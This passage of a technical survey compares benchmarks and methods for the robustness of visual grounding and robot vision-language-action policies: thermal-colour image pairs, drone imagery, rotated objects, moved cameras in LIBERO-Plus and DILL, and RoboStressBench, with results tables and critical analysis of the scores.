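RGBT-VGNet provides a more direct comparison, because it was tested with and without its LoRA matrices. It uses one set for colour images and another, at least as wide, for thermal images, since CLIP learned almost entirely from colour photographs. On RefFLIR, adding both sets raised accuracy from 67.4 to 90.6 on testA and from 41.6 to 66.3 on testB, the dark split. The testB score rose from 62% of the testA score to 73%. Adapting CLIP therefore helps a lot, but the comparison is with no adaptation at all,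 so another way of training might help as much.

Another component uses the phrase to select which features of the two images to combine. It added only 1 to 2 points on testB. The complete model scored 67.2, 81.9 and 64.1 on the three testB subsets. Among the December models, it had the best dark score on RefM3FD but not on the other two parts.

Zhao and colleagues write that adding a second image consistently improves accuracy, by about 10% on average, but their full-test scores show a smaller gain over colour alone. In the 25 published comparisons of the same earlier model with and without thermal images, the average gain was 2 points, and accuracy fell in 8. OneRef-L, for example, dropped from 64.6 to 60.9 on RefFLIR. A thermal image contains useful information in the dark, but a model has to combine it well with the photograph to benefit.

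### Multimodal language models with paired images

In *Beyond Paired Inputs* (November 2026), Zhao, Xu and colleagues gave the paired images to multimodal language models. They also introduced RelMLLM, a version of Qwen3-VL that they trained to judge which image to rely on. The table gives Acc@0.5 with both images.

| Model | Full test | RefFLIR testA | RefFLIR testB | RefMFAD testA | RefMFAD testB |
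|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RelMLLM-8B | 73.3 | 93.2 | 72.5 | 86.6 | 66.5 |
| RGBT-VGNet | 71.3 | 89.6 | 69.2 | 91.3 | 64.8 |
| GLM-4.6V | 71.2 | 93.6 | 70.3 | 84.3 | 62.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 70.8 | 92.2 | 69.9 | 86.2 | 63.2 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 53.5 | 62.8 | 51.7 | 65.6 | 43.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-Plus | 49.7 | 91.5 | 71.8 | 61.1 | 33.0 |
| LLaVA-OV-1.5-8B | 1.4 | 7.7 | 4.4 | 0.4 | 0.3 |

Qwen3-VL-8B scored within half a point of RGBT-VGNet without training on this dataset. An older Qwen model wrote the dataset's phrases, which may favor other Qwen models, but GLM-4.6V, from a different family, scored slightly higher than Qwen3-VL-8B.

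LLaVA-OV-1.5-8B's score of 1.4 likely comes from the way it writes boxes. Models express coordinates on different scales, and a scoring program must use the same scale as the model. For example, on a scale from 0 to 1000, a pedestrian in the middle of the picture is centred at (500, 500). If the program treats those numbers as pixels in an image 640 pixels wide and 512 high, the point lands near the bottom edge. Poor vision is very unlikely to be the cause, because in the same paper the model answered 82.7% of yes-or-no questions about colour images correctly, close to Qwen3-VL-8B's 83.7%. Darkness is not the cause either, because the model also failed on testA, which has only normal-size objects in good light.

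A similar problem might affect Qwen3-VL-Plus, which was about as accurate as Qwen3-VL-8B on RefFLIR but 25 points worse on RefMFAD's normal-size, well-lit objects. InternVL3.5-8B's score of 53.5 is harder to interpret because its errors could come from vision, the coordinates or both.

Adding the thermal image to the colour photograph lowered accuracy in most combinations of open model and test subset. One plausible reason is that these models have seen few thermal images in training, so the extra image may distract them more than it helps. On the thermal questions in the same yes-or-no set, LLaVA-OV-1.5-8B scored only 55.7%, where guessing would give 50%.

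### Learning which image to rely on

RelMLLM learns from cases in which the photograph and the thermal image each did or did not lead to the right box, rather than simply using the thermal image whenever the scene is dark. Zhao, Xu and colleagues point out that this simple rule fails when the thermal camera is faulty and the dark photograph still shows the target.

To prepare the training examples, the researchers ran an untrained copy of the model on each pair, once with the colour image, once with the thermal image and once with both. They measured the IoU of each predicted box with the true one and used a set of rules to turn the three values into a label. The IoU values below are invented, and the success threshold is assumed to be 0.5.

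| Colour only | Thermal only | Both | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.80 | The images agree: use both |
| 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.80 | Thermal adds what colour lacks: rely on thermal |
| 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.10 | Colour is misleading: rely on thermal |
| 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.70 | Each supplies part of the evidence: use both |
| 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.10 | Uncertain: rely on neither |

This produced 5,000 labelled examples without anyone judging image quality by hand. The labels describe what helped the original model, so a clear thermal image can count as unreliable if that model could not use it.

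RelMLLM then learned to write down its evidence from each image, a judgement of how reliable each one is, and finally the box. For each example it produced four responses, and reinforcement learning made the higher-scoring ones more likely. The score rewarded an accurate box, a correct judgement of the two images and consistency between the judgement and the box. Part of the consistency reward was

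$$R_{\text{dec}} = \mathrm{IoU} \times (0.5 + 0.5\,R_{\text{match}}),$$

where $R_{\text{match}}$ runs from 0 to 1 and measures how well the written judgement agrees with the label. A box with an IoU of 0.8 earns 0.8 with a fully matching judgement and 0.4 with a completely wrong one. A good judgement followed by a box in the wrong place earns nothing from this term. Once trained, the model needs only one run per image pair.

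The researchers tested it on Degraded-1K, a set of 1,000 pairs in which they had artificially damaged the colour image, the thermal image or both. None of the training images had such damage. These are the results for the 8-billion-parameter model.

| Version | Colour damaged | Thermal damaged | Both damaged | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 33.3 | 35.1 | 12.9 | 27.1 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 43.8 | 52.9 | 38.6 | 45.1 |
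| RelMLLM without the reward for judging the images | 45.1 | 55.9 | 41.0 | 47.3 |
| RelMLLM without the consistency reward | 55.6 | 72.1 | 47.9 | 58.5 |
| RelMLLM | 57.4 | 74.5 | 51.5 | 61.1 |

Ordinary fine-tuning accounts for 18 of the 34 points that RelMLLM gained. It involved no damaged images, so it probably taught the model to handle two images and give boxes in the right form. Much of the original model's failure was therefore probably not a failure of vision. The reward for judging the images added about 14 points, raising the score from 47.3 to 61.1. Reinforcement learning that rewards only the final answer reached 31.7, but the paper's comparison of this version with RelMLLM may exaggerate the effect of the judgements if the simpler version skipped the initial fine-tuning.

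Qwen3-VL-8B found only 35.1% of objects when the thermal image was damaged but the colour photograph was intact. Telling the model which image was good and removing the other raised accuracy considerably, so a damaged second image can be worse than none. This did not help when both images were damaged, because the model then had to combine what remained in each. The paper gives no scores for the same 1,000 pairs without damage, so retention cannot be calculated. On the ordinary test set, RelMLLM scored only 2.5 points higher than Qwen3-VL-8B.

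The 4-billion-parameter version improved from 16.4 to 48.7 overall but reached only 28.1 when both images were damaged. In 201 of those 334 cases it gave no valid box, often after judging both images unreliable. It was correct in about 94 of the other 133, or 71%, though those may have been the easier cases. Most of its failures were missing answers rather than misplaced boxes. For a kitchen robot, giving no answer may be safer than reaching for the wrong object, but both count as failures under Acc@0.5. *RGBX-R1* (2026) criticises some multi-sensor tracking systems for the opposite fault, giving a location even when the target is absent or a sensor has failed.

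### Building the extra sensor into the model

*Thermo-VL* (Thushara, Ranasinghe and colleagues, 2026) adds a thermal encoder to Molmo-7B, a multimodal language model whose weights stay frozen. For each image patch, a small network uses the question and the colour and thermal images to calculate a correction to the colour features. A gate between 0 and 1 sets how much of the correction to apply.

On questions that require both the colour and thermal images, Thermo-VL scored 89.0%, compared with 75.8% for the original Molmo. Both scored 88.7% on questions about colour images. The comparison favours Thermo-VL because Molmo had no training with thermal images. LLaVA-Next, which also had none, still scored 85.9% when given both images. All the questions have yes-or-no answers, so the result does not show that Thermo-VL would draw better boxes. The researchers also assume that the two images line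 up exactly and did not test misaligned pairs.

Another option is event cameras, which record changes in brightness at each pixel and keep working in scenes too dark or too bright for an ordinary camera. *Learning to See through Illumination Extremes with Event Streaming* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests them at 17 brightness levels, from a twentieth of normal to twenty times normal. Adding event images raised a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's average accuracy on multiple-choice questions from 44.7% to 53.1%.

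## Changes of viewpoint: drones, rotated objects and moved cameras

Moving the camera changes the correct bounding box, unlike adding fog, darkening the image or replacing the background. It also changes the object's apparent size, which side is visible and how much of it is hidden. From directly above, for example, a red cup looks like a ring with a handle, and any pattern on its side is hidden. Most viewpoint tests change the angle, size and occlusion together, so it is hard to tell which of them caused a drop in accuracy.

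### Phrases that depend on the camera

"The cup on the tray" describes the same cup from anywhere in the kitchen, but "the cup left of the kettle" may not. Suppose that, from the first camera position, the cup stands 10 cm to the left of the kettle and 30 cm behind it. The camera then moves to the right along a circle around the kettle, through an angle $\theta$. If it is far enough away for perspective to be ignored, the cup's sideways distance from the kettle in centimetres is

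$$x(\theta) = -10\cos\theta + 30\sin\theta,$$

where a negative value means left. At the start this is −10. At about 18° it is zero, and the kettle may hide the cup completely. At 30° it is +6, so the cup is now on the right and the phrase is false. "The cup behind the kettle" stays true much longer, until the camera has gone about 108° round.

The new view may also reveal a second cup to the left of the kettle. The phrase then describes that cup instead, and a model that still boxes the first one has made a real mistake. Some phrases are ambiguous even from a fixed position. For example, "in front of the car" can mean near the bonnet or between the car and the camera.

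Annotators therefore have to recheck each phrase after every camera move. One alternative is to write new phrases for the new images, as RefDrone did.

### Aerial images: RefDrone

Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *RefDrone*, built a grounding test from photographs that drones had taken at various heights and in various light. It has 8,536 images and 17,900 phrases, such as "the red cars on the main roads". GPT-4o grouped the objects and wrote the phrases, and people reviewed them. A phrase refers to 3.8 objects on average and to as many as 242, while 847 phrases refer to nothing in the image. (Some of those 847 are phrases that repeatedly failed review, so a few may in fact match something.)

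Acc@0.5 assumes a single target, so Sun and colleagues count objects instead:

$$\mathrm{Acc} = \frac{TP + TN}{TP + TN + FP + FN}.$$

$TP$ is the number of objects the model boxed with an IoU of at least 0.5, $FP$ the number of wrong boxes and $FN$ the number of missed objects. $TN$ is the number of phrases without a target for which the model drew no box. If a street has four red cars and the model boxes three of them and one white car, it scores 3/5, or 60%.

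In February 2025, CogVLM scored highest of 13 models tested without training on RefDrone, with 8.3%. Grounding DINO scored about 2%. Three of the multimodal language models could return only one box, so they could not locate every object when a phrase referred to a group. Training on RefDrone raised Grounding DINO's score to 19% to 20%, depending on its size. NGDINO, a modified version of Grounding DINO that also predicts how many objects the phrase refers to, reached 21% to 22%.

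In 2026 the researchers added newer models and separated the scores by object size, counting objects that cover less than 32 by 32 pixels as small and those that cover more than 96 by 96 as large.

| Model | Trained on RefDrone | Small | Medium | Large | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.5V | no | 7.7 | 27.8 | 29.2 | 22.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | no | 20.1 | 43.6 | 50.3 | 35.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | no | 26.5 | 51.6 | 55.8 | 41.9 |
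| Grounding DINO-T | yes | 38.6 | 56.7 | 66.1 | 51.6 |
| NGDINO-B | yes | 44.1 | 62.6 | 68.2 | 57.2 |

After training, the small Grounding DINO scored 19.0% in the 2025 results and 51.6% in the 2026 results. The model had not changed, so the difference probably comes from the training or scoring settings, and scores from the two years should not be compared.

### Tiny targets or an unusual angle?

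Accuracy clearly depends on object size. Qwen3-VL-8B was right two and a half times as often on large objects as on small ones. If it did as well on all objects as on large ones, its overall score would be about 50% instead of 35%. Training on aerial images did not remove the gap between large and small objects, which is still 24 points for NGDINO-B.

Drone images are difficult partly because the objects in them can be very small. The smallest objects in RefDrone cover 64 pixels, or 8 by 8. Shifting a box of that size sideways by 3 pixels is enough to bring its IoU below 0.5. Qwen3-VL gives coordinates on a scale from 0 to 1000, so in an image 2,000 pixels wide, one step is 2 pixels. Many models also shrink the image before processing it, which Sun and colleagues blame for the poor results of multimodal language models on small objects.

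But even the largest version of Qwen3-VL scored only 56% on large objects, and small object size can't explain those errors. The drone's angle might explain them, but so might crowding, since the same model scored 56% on phrases with one target and 39% on phrases with four or more. RefDrone has no photographs of the same streets from the ground, and its published scores do not separate steep camera angles from shallow ones, so the size of the loss due to angle is unknown. The gain from training on RefDrone does not isolate the effect of angle either, because the detector learns to handle steep angles, tiny objects and phrases with many targets all at once.

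### Moved, shrunk and rotated objects: V²R-Bench

A drone photograph combines changes that an image editor can make separately. *V²R-Bench* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) varied an object's position in the frame, scale, orientation and context. It used ten objects (eight animals, a car and a plane) and arrows pointing in eight directions. Image-processing programs and an inpainting model placed these on plain colours or realistic scenes, at between a twentieth and a half of the background's size. The researchers also edited images from existing benchmarks, but only where the original answer stayed correct. The whole set has 428,000 images.

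These edits imitate only part of a change of viewpoint. Rotating a picture of a cat shows the same side tilted, whereas moving the camera around the cat shows another side.

The main tasks were to name the object and to give the arrow's direction. Besides accuracy, Fan and colleagues measured consistency. If $M_v$ is the score on version $v$ of an image, $\overline{M}$ the average score and $N$ the number of versions, then

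$$C = 1 - \sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{v}\big(M_v - \overline{M}\big)^2}.$$

Two other measures compare the wording and meaning of the model's answers across versions. The table shows results for five of the 21 models, as percentages.

| Model | Object, varied position | Object, varied scale | Arrow, varied position | Arrow, varied orientation | Consistency, object and position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
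| GPT-4o | 31.5 | 31.9 | 78.2 | 77.2 | 98.3 |
| Molmo-7B-D | 26.0 | 27.8 | 62.6 | 64.6 | 91.1 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 5.9 | 17.5 | 40.2 | 42.7 | 94.5 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 5.6 | 17.4 | 39.9 | 42.4 | 95.5 |
| Phi-3-Vision | 1.5 | 6.4 | 36.7 | 37.9 | 96.8 |

The consistency score has a severe floor effect because a model that is wrong on every version gets a perfect 1. Phi-3-Vision named almost no objects correctly but scored higher on consistency than Molmo, which named a quarter correctly.

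The accuracy figures are also doubtful. Qwen2-VL reportedly named a cat or a plane only 6% of the time, which is surprisingly low. Strict marking may be partly responsible, for example if "dog" did not count for a Shiba. For 13 of the 21 models, the reported accuracies for orientation and context are identical to the decimal in both tasks. Two different sets of images are unlikely to produce so many identical scores, so the table cannot show which change is harder.

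LLaVA's accuracy fell steadily as the object shrank to about a hundredth of the image, then stayed at its minimum for smaller objects. Seven models did slightly better near the edges of the image than in the middle. Qwen2-VL, for instance, read 44% of the arrows correctly near the edges and 39% in the middle. A small turn of the camera could therefore change a model's answer just by moving the object within the frame.

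Only two of the tasks require the model to give a location. In one, it reads the coordinates of a point on a plot, and in the other it lists the points along a path. Qwen2-VL got 48.7% of the single points and 6.0% of the whole paths right. Phi-3-Vision got 70.7% and 6.2%, and LLaVA-1.6 got 1.3% and 0%. Even these tasks are closer to reading a chart than to grounding, because the model isn't given a phrase that identifies which of several objects to find.

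### Is the projector to blame?

Fan and colleagues trace the main cause to the projector, the small network that turns the vision encoder's features into vectors for the language model. They trained linear classifiers on the features before and after this step to test how easily the object and the arrow could be identified from them. For LLaVA-1.6, accuracy fell from 40.6% before the projector to 14.1% after it on objects, and from 91.2% to 20.7% on arrows. For InternVL, accuracy on arrows fell from 96.4% to 33.9%.

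Qwen2-VL is a counterexample. Its projector lost no information, with accuracy rising from 44.6% to 65.9% on objects and staying at 100% on arrows. Yet its answers were hardly better than those of LLaVA-1.5, whose projector lost a great deal. Evidently, the language model can still fail to use information that survives the projector.

Another of their experiments supports this. They replaced the image with a grid of text in which one word was the target and asked language models for its coordinates. The models usually named the word correctly, but none gave the right coordinates more than 6% of the time. The grid is a poor substitute for an image because language models split text into tokens that do not line up with columns. Still, the result is a reason to look for location errors in the language model as well as the projector, especially in models that output bounding boxes as text.

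The researchers conclude that the architecture causes the weakness, because training on more varied images helped little. But they also say they probably had too few training images, so the cause is still uncertain. Later experiments with robots produced much larger gains from training.

### Moving a robot's camera: LIBERO-Plus

A vision-language-action model extends a vision-language model to output robot movements. It is one kind of policy, a program that chooses the robot's next movement from what its cameras show. LIBERO is a standard set of simulated tasks for a robot arm, such as putting soup and butter into a basket. Policies learn these tasks from recorded demonstrations.

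*LIBERO-Plus* (2025) repeats the LIBERO tasks, changing one of seven factors at a time: the camera, the light, the background, sensor noise, the arrangement of objects, the arm's starting position or the wording of the instruction. *DIVA* (2026) counts 10,030 variants in LIBERO-Plus, of which 1,599 change the camera. *See What Matters* (2026) lists changes to the camera's distance, position and orientation. LIBERO-Plus sorts the variants into five levels of difficulty by how many of four existing policies could complete them.

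*Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, September 2026) compares its own method, DILL, with five earlier policies on the visual changes. None of the policies was trained on images from LIBERO-Plus. The figures are percentages of tasks completed, and the last column is the average loss in percentage points over the four changes.

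| Policy | Unchanged | Camera | Light | Background | Noise | Average drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 76.5 | 0.8 | 8.1 | 34.8 | 15.2 | 61.8 |
| WorldVLA | 79.1 | 0.1 | 43.7 | 17.1 | 10.9 | 61.2 |
| NORA | 87.9 | 2.2 | 45.7 | 58.6 | 12.8 | 58.1 |
| UniVLA | 95.5 | 1.8 | 69.0 | 81.0 | 21.2 | 52.3 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 95.3 | 10.4 | 76.8 | 93.6 | 49.9 | 37.6 |
| DILL's control | 82.0 | 39.3 | 56.8 | 50.5 | 6.3 | 43.8 |
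| DILL | 81.6 | 68.4 | 69.4 | 70.0 | 68.7 | 12.5 |

OpenVLA-OFT lost 1.7 points when the background changed but 84.9 when the camera was moved. It also completed more tasks than DILL under changes of background and light, so DILL's lead comes entirely from the tests with a moved camera and with noise. OpenVLA-OFT would be the better choice for a robot with a fixed camera in a room that is often redecorated.

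How much the older policies' scores drop when the camera moves also depends on how many cameras they have. Kim and colleagues compared only policies that use one outside camera. In the *LIBERO-Plus* table, one version of OpenVLA-OFT scores the same 10.4% with a moved camera, while the standard version scores 56.4%. The standard version probably does better because it also uses a camera on the robot's wrist, whose view stays useful when the outside camera moves.

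Moved cameras are still difficult for some of the newest policies. The model in *ΔWAM* (2026) completed 87.8% of all LIBERO-Plus tasks in October 2026, the best total in its comparison, but only 60.9% of those with a moved camera, 14.9 points behind the best competitor.

### How DILL trains

DILL starts from the idea that a policy can learn the wrong cue. If all demonstrations of one task are filmed from the left and all those of another from the right, the camera angle predicts the correct movements just as well as the instruction does. The policy may then rely on the angle and ignore the instruction.

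The first stage trains two video encoders on 8.4 million frames from other robot datasets. A program changes the viewpoint, surroundings, camera characteristics or image quality of short clips. The task encoder has to give similar vectors to two altered copies of the same clip, and the domain encoder has to give similar vectors to different clips with the same alteration. Both use a contrastive loss. If $z$ is the vector of one clip, $z^+$ the vector of its partner and $z_k$ runs over the partner and the other candidates in the batch, the loss is

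$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z, z^+)/\tau)}{\sum_k \exp(\mathrm{sim}(z, z_k)/\tau)},$$

where $\mathrm{sim}$ is the cosine similarity and $\tau$ a constant. Take $\tau = 0.1$ and just two candidates. If the task encoder gives a clip a similarity of 0.9 with its own copy from another angle and 0.3 with a different clip from the same angle, the loss is close to zero. If the two similarities are reversed, the loss is 6. A further term discourages overlap between the information in the task vector and the information in the domain vector.

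In the second stage, the policy learns to copy the demonstrated movements and to predict the task vector for the next few moments. A separate part of the policy represents the present scene and is penalized for carrying information from the domain vector. Both parts feed the network that chooses the movements. The two encoders are needed only in training.

Kim and colleagues trained linear classifiers to recognise the viewpoint, light or noise from the policy's internal features, to see how much of that information remained. The classifiers were right 64.4% of the time for an ordinary policy and 25.4% for DILL, compared with 21.7% for guessing.

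A grounding model could not simply copy this method, because the correct box changes when the camera moves, while the correct arm movement stays the same. A model that discarded all information about the viewpoint could still recognise the cup, but it would lack the information needed to place the box.

### Altered images or a better training goal?

Kim and colleagues conclude that training on altered images does not alone explain DILL's robustness. They trained a control policy with the same architecture on the same altered images, but only to copy the movements. It matched DILL on unchanged tasks but completed 39.3% of tasks with a moved camera, compared with DILL's 68.4%.

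However, the control completed only 6.3% of the noisy tasks, fewer than any of the outside policies, even though its training images included noise. Something in its training may have gone wrong, which would exaggerate DILL's advantage. There is also no LIBERO-Plus score for the same architecture trained without altered images, so the benefit of those images is unknown.

*Cross-View Action Consistency for Camera-Robust Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) reports a much larger effect of data. A policy trained with the normal camera completed 16.8% of the tasks when the camera was moved. Training it to copy the same movements from pairs of views, rendered from different cameras at the same moments of the demonstrations, raised success to 79.8%. Adding a training goal that links the two views of each moment raised it to 87.2%, so the data accounted for 63 of the 70 points gained.

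The two studies are compatible because the pairs in the August study showed the LIBERO tasks themselves from new angles, whereas DILL's altered images came from other datasets. Showing the policy its own tasks from many angles seems to be the most effective remedy when a simulator can produce the images, but DILL's method may be more useful otherwise.

### Finding the object and reaching for it

Task completion does not measure grounding. Suppose a policy has learned from a fixed camera to reach 20 cm to the left for a cup at pixel 300 and 10 cm to the left for a cup at pixel 400. If the camera turns slightly, a cup that was at pixel 300 may appear at pixel 400. The policy can locate the cup perfectly in the image and still stop the gripper 10 cm short of it.

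*Beyond World-Frame Action Heads* (2026) addresses the step of turning a location into a movement. Its policy expresses movements relative to a local frame that it derives from the image, instead of in fixed coordinates. It completed 69.7% of the LIBERO-Plus tasks with a moved camera, and it improved most on those tasks and on tasks where the arm started in a different position. This is indirect evidence that some of other policies' failures occur at this step. However, the new training could also have improved how the policy finds objects, which the researchers did not measure separately.

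Another approach is to have the policy write its plan before acting. Wu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Do What You Say*, trained such a policy on LIBERO tasks. On familiar tasks its written plans were always right, and most failures came from movements that did not carry out the plan. The researchers therefore had the policy propose ten sequences of movements, simulated the outcome of each and had GPT-4o choose one that fulfilled the plan. With this selection step, the policy completed 94% to 97% of familiar tasks. When both the viewpoint and the background changed, it completed 45%, over 17% more than the next-best method.

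The gain means that the policy could often produce a successful movement from the new viewpoint but did not reliably choose it. It does not show why the rejected movements failed. In one of the paper's examples, the plan names the soup but the gripper picks up the cream cheese, which could be a grounding error. In other cases the movement was imprecise. GPT-4o rejects both kinds of movement. The paper doesn't report how accurate the plans were under the changed viewpoint. The method also predicted outcomes with an exact simulator, which a robot in a real kitchen doesn't have.

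Kim and colleagues came closer to separating the two kinds of failure by counting how often a policy did the wrong task. They divided ten LIBERO tasks into two groups, showed one group only from the left and the other only from the right during training, and swapped the sides for the test. The last column below gives the share of attempts in which the policy carried out a task it had seen from the test viewpoint during training instead of the task in the instruction.

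| Version | Success, familiar pairing | Success, swapped sides | Wrong task, swapped sides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary policy | 68% | 0% | 73% |
| With altered images | 82% | 2% | 69% |
| DILL without predicting the future | 50% | 62% | 3% |
| DILL | 66% | 58% | 5% |

In most attempts from the new angle, the ordinary policy skilfully performed the wrong task. DILL almost never did this, but it still failed in about 37% of attempts without switching to the wrong task. It also failed in 34% of attempts from familiar angles, so most of these failures are probably ordinary movement errors. The version without future prediction avoided the wrong task just as well, so separating task from viewpoint seems to matter more than the prediction.

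A test on a real robot arm is even closer to grounding, because one of its two tasks was to point at a cup of a given colour (the other was to place a die). In the demonstrations, the camera was always on the left when the target was red and on the right when it was blue. When the sides were reversed, the ordinary policy followed the instruction in 29.7% of attempts and acted on the wrong colour in 47.2%. DILL followed it in 80.2% and never acted on the wrong colour. The experiment shows whether a policy confuses viewpoint with target. Because both camera positions appeared in training, it does not show whether the policy can find a cup from a new angle.

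It is unclear how well DILL understands phrases. When LIBERO-Plus reworded the instructions without changing their meaning, DILL's success rate fell from 81.6% to 2.9%, while OpenVLA-OFT still completed 70.5% of tasks. DILL works well with a moved camera when it has already learned the instruction, but it usually fails when the same request is worded differently.

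## Material, viewpoint, lighting and geometry compared: RoboStressBench

The benchmarks so far each test one or two kinds of change, on different images and different models, so it is hard to tell whether, for example, darkness hurts performance more than clutter. RoboStressBench, from June 2026, tests the same 16 models on many kinds of visual difficulty in one collection of robot scenes.

### Four factors in every image

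Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *RoboStressBench*, start from the way computer graphics programs calculate a picture. The light that leaves a point $\mathbf{x}$ on a surface towards the camera is

$$L_o(\mathbf{x}, \omega_o) = \int_{\Omega} f_r(\mathbf{x}, \omega_i, \omega_o)\, L_i(\mathbf{x}, \omega_i)\, \max(0, \omega_i \cdot \mathbf{n})\, d\omega_i.$$

Here $L_i$ is the light arriving from direction $\omega_i$, and $f_r$ describes how strongly the material reflects that light towards the camera, which lies in direction $\omega_o$. The vector $\mathbf{n}$ is the direction the surface faces, and the last factor reduces the contribution of light that strikes the surface at a slant. The integral adds up the light from all incoming directions. Wu and colleagues shorten this to $I = \mathcal{F}(M, V, L, G)$, which treats an image as a function of material, viewpoint, lighting and geometry.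 They then list 16 kinds of "stress", which are physically plausible conditions that make the relevant evidence harder to see.

| Factor | Examples | Kinds of stress |
|---|---|---|
| Material | 2,785 | dark surfaces, low contrast with the background, complex texture, transparency, misleading reflections |
| Viewpoint | 1,292 | extreme angles, objects cut off by the frame, small size |
| Lighting | 1,753 | too much or too little light, in the whole image or part of it |
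| Geometry | 3,327 | hidden objects, bent or folded objects, stacks, clutter |

The factors multiply, so different causes can produce the same pixels. A black cup that reflects 5% of the light in a bright kitchen looks as dark as a grey cup that reflects 50% in a kitchen with a tenth of the light. Real scenes also combine several difficulties, so one example can have several labels. This is why the counts in the table add up to 9,157, although the benchmark has 7,183 examples.

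The lighting and viewpoint categories match two of the changes in this report. RoboStressBench splits changes of background between material (a patterned tabletop) and geometry (clutter). It includes no drawings or other changes of style.

### Where the examples come from

Annotators found 2,927 of the examples by searching eight existing datasets for images that were already difficult. Another 1,660 come from the internet or the researchers' own cameras. The remaining 2,596 are ordinary images that the researchers altered with the image generators Gemini-3-Pro-Image and Qwen-Image-Edit.

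Each editing instruction specifies one change and what must stay the same. For example, to surround an object with clutter, the researchers drew a red rectangle around it and instructed the generator to keep everything inside the rectangle fixed, add items outside it and leave the rectangle out of the result. Other edits put a crumpled cloth on a table, a patch of glare on a surface or a dense ornamental pattern on a tabletop.

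An edit can make the original answer wrong, so the researchers resized the original and edited images to the same resolution and checked whether the target still covered the same pixels. If it did, they reused the original point or box. If not, annotators marked the target again. People also checked that the intended stress was visible and that the question still made sense.

Image editing suits some factors better than others. A generator can add glare without changing the layout, but to show a cup from a new angle it has to invent the side hidden in the original photo. A simulator like LIBERO-Plus's can render that side correctly. A photo edited to look dark may also lack the sensor noise of the real night photos in RGBT-GroundBench.

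In 3,411 of the examples, the model has to locate a target, and in 949 it has to locate a place to put something. The other 2,823 are multiple-choice questions about spatial relations, the state of objects and what to do next.

### The paired subset and the floor effect

For the edited images, Wu and colleagues could ask the same question about the same scene before and after the change. They report the percentage of correct answers for five families of open models.

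| Family | Original images | Edited images | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL | 51.0 | 35.5 | 70% |
| Qwen3.5 | 53.5 | 36.8 | 69% |
| Qwen3.6 | 64.3 | 40.1 | 62% |
| InternVL3.5 | 10.0 | 9.9 | 99% |
| Molmo2 | 12.2 | 11.5 | 94% |

The three Qwen families lost between 15 and 24 points. Qwen3.6 lost the most but still scored highest of the three on the edited images. Its higher scores may be partly due to size, because the smallest Qwen3.6 model tested has 27 billion parameters, while the other two families include models with 4 billion.

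InternVL3.5's and Molmo2's scores barely fell because of a floor effect: both models were already wrong on about nine out of ten original images. If InternVL3.5 kept 70% of its score, as Qwen3-VL did, it would drop only 3 points, from 10 to 7, compared with Qwen3-VL's drop of 15.5.

Retention is just as misleading here, although it is meant to correct for a low starting score. The few answers a failing model gets right may depend very little on the image. For example, a model that guesses among four options is right a quarter of the time whether the kitchen is bright or dark, so its retention is 100%.

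Judging by InternVL3.5's low score, at least four-fifths of the pairs are probably grounding examples. Its three versions answer about 55% of the multiple-choice questions correctly on the whole benchmark. If such questions made up a fifth of the pairs, it would score about 11% even if it failed every grounding example. The Qwen models' losses on the pairs are therefore good evidence about grounding.

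But some of that loss may come from the labels. An image generator can shift objects slightly because it redraws the whole picture. If a 100-pixel-wide cup moves sideways by 3 pixels and the annotators keep the old box, a perfect prediction has an IoU of only 0.94 with that box. Wu and colleagues require an IoU of 0.95 in their main results, and probably did here too. The annotators looked for such shifts, but 3 pixels are easy to overlook. Scores for the same pairs at an IoU of 0.50 would show how much of the loss is not due to these small label errors.

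### Grounding scores of the 16 models

The next table covers the full benchmark, in which every image is difficult in some way. The first two columns combine points with boxes at an IoU of 0.95, and the last three separate them. All scores are from June 2026.

| Model | Placement | Target | Points | Boxes, IoU 0.50 | Boxes, IoU 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 34.1 | 31.9 | 50.1 | 80.4 | 26.6 |
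| Qwen3-VL-8B | 45.3 | 36.2 | 54.4 | 79.7 | 24.7 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B | 39.4 | 41.1 | 53.5 | 82.0 | 30.4 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 39.4 | 37.1 | 52.0 | 82.0 | 25.7 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 45.2 | 37.8 | 56.9 | 82.6 | 25.5 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 57.2 | 44.9 | 64.3 | 83.1 | 34.3 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 50.3 | 42.5 | 58.9 | 82.0 | 32.1 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 54.7 | 45.0 | 63.3 | 83.3 | 34.5 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 52.1 | 39.7 | 59.9 | 80.6 | 28.0 |
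| InternVL3.5-4B | 32.5 | 13.6 | 37.7 | 18.8 | 0.5 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 33.9 | 12.8 | 37.1 | 27.6 | 0.5 |
| InternVL3.5-14B | 29.5 | 9.2 | 28.0 | 7.9 | 0.0 |
| Molmo2-4B | 36.7 | 12.8 | 38.2 | 3.4 | 0.0 |
| Molmo2-8B | 36.5 | 18.1 | 49.5 | 4.4 | 0.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.0 | 33.2 | 58.3 | 60.3 | 18.8 |
| GPT-5.5 | 54.6 | 30.5 | 60.4 | 80.3 | 15.0 |

Molmo2-8B points almost as accurately as Qwen3-VL-4B, but its boxes almost always fail, even at the loose threshold. It evidently finds many of the objects but cannot express their extent in the required form. The first Molmo models already gave locations mainly as points. Clark, Yang and colleagues (2026), who work on the Molmo models, point out that a model must learn a complicated coordinate system before it can write locations as text. They instead let the model select the visual tokens that contain the target.

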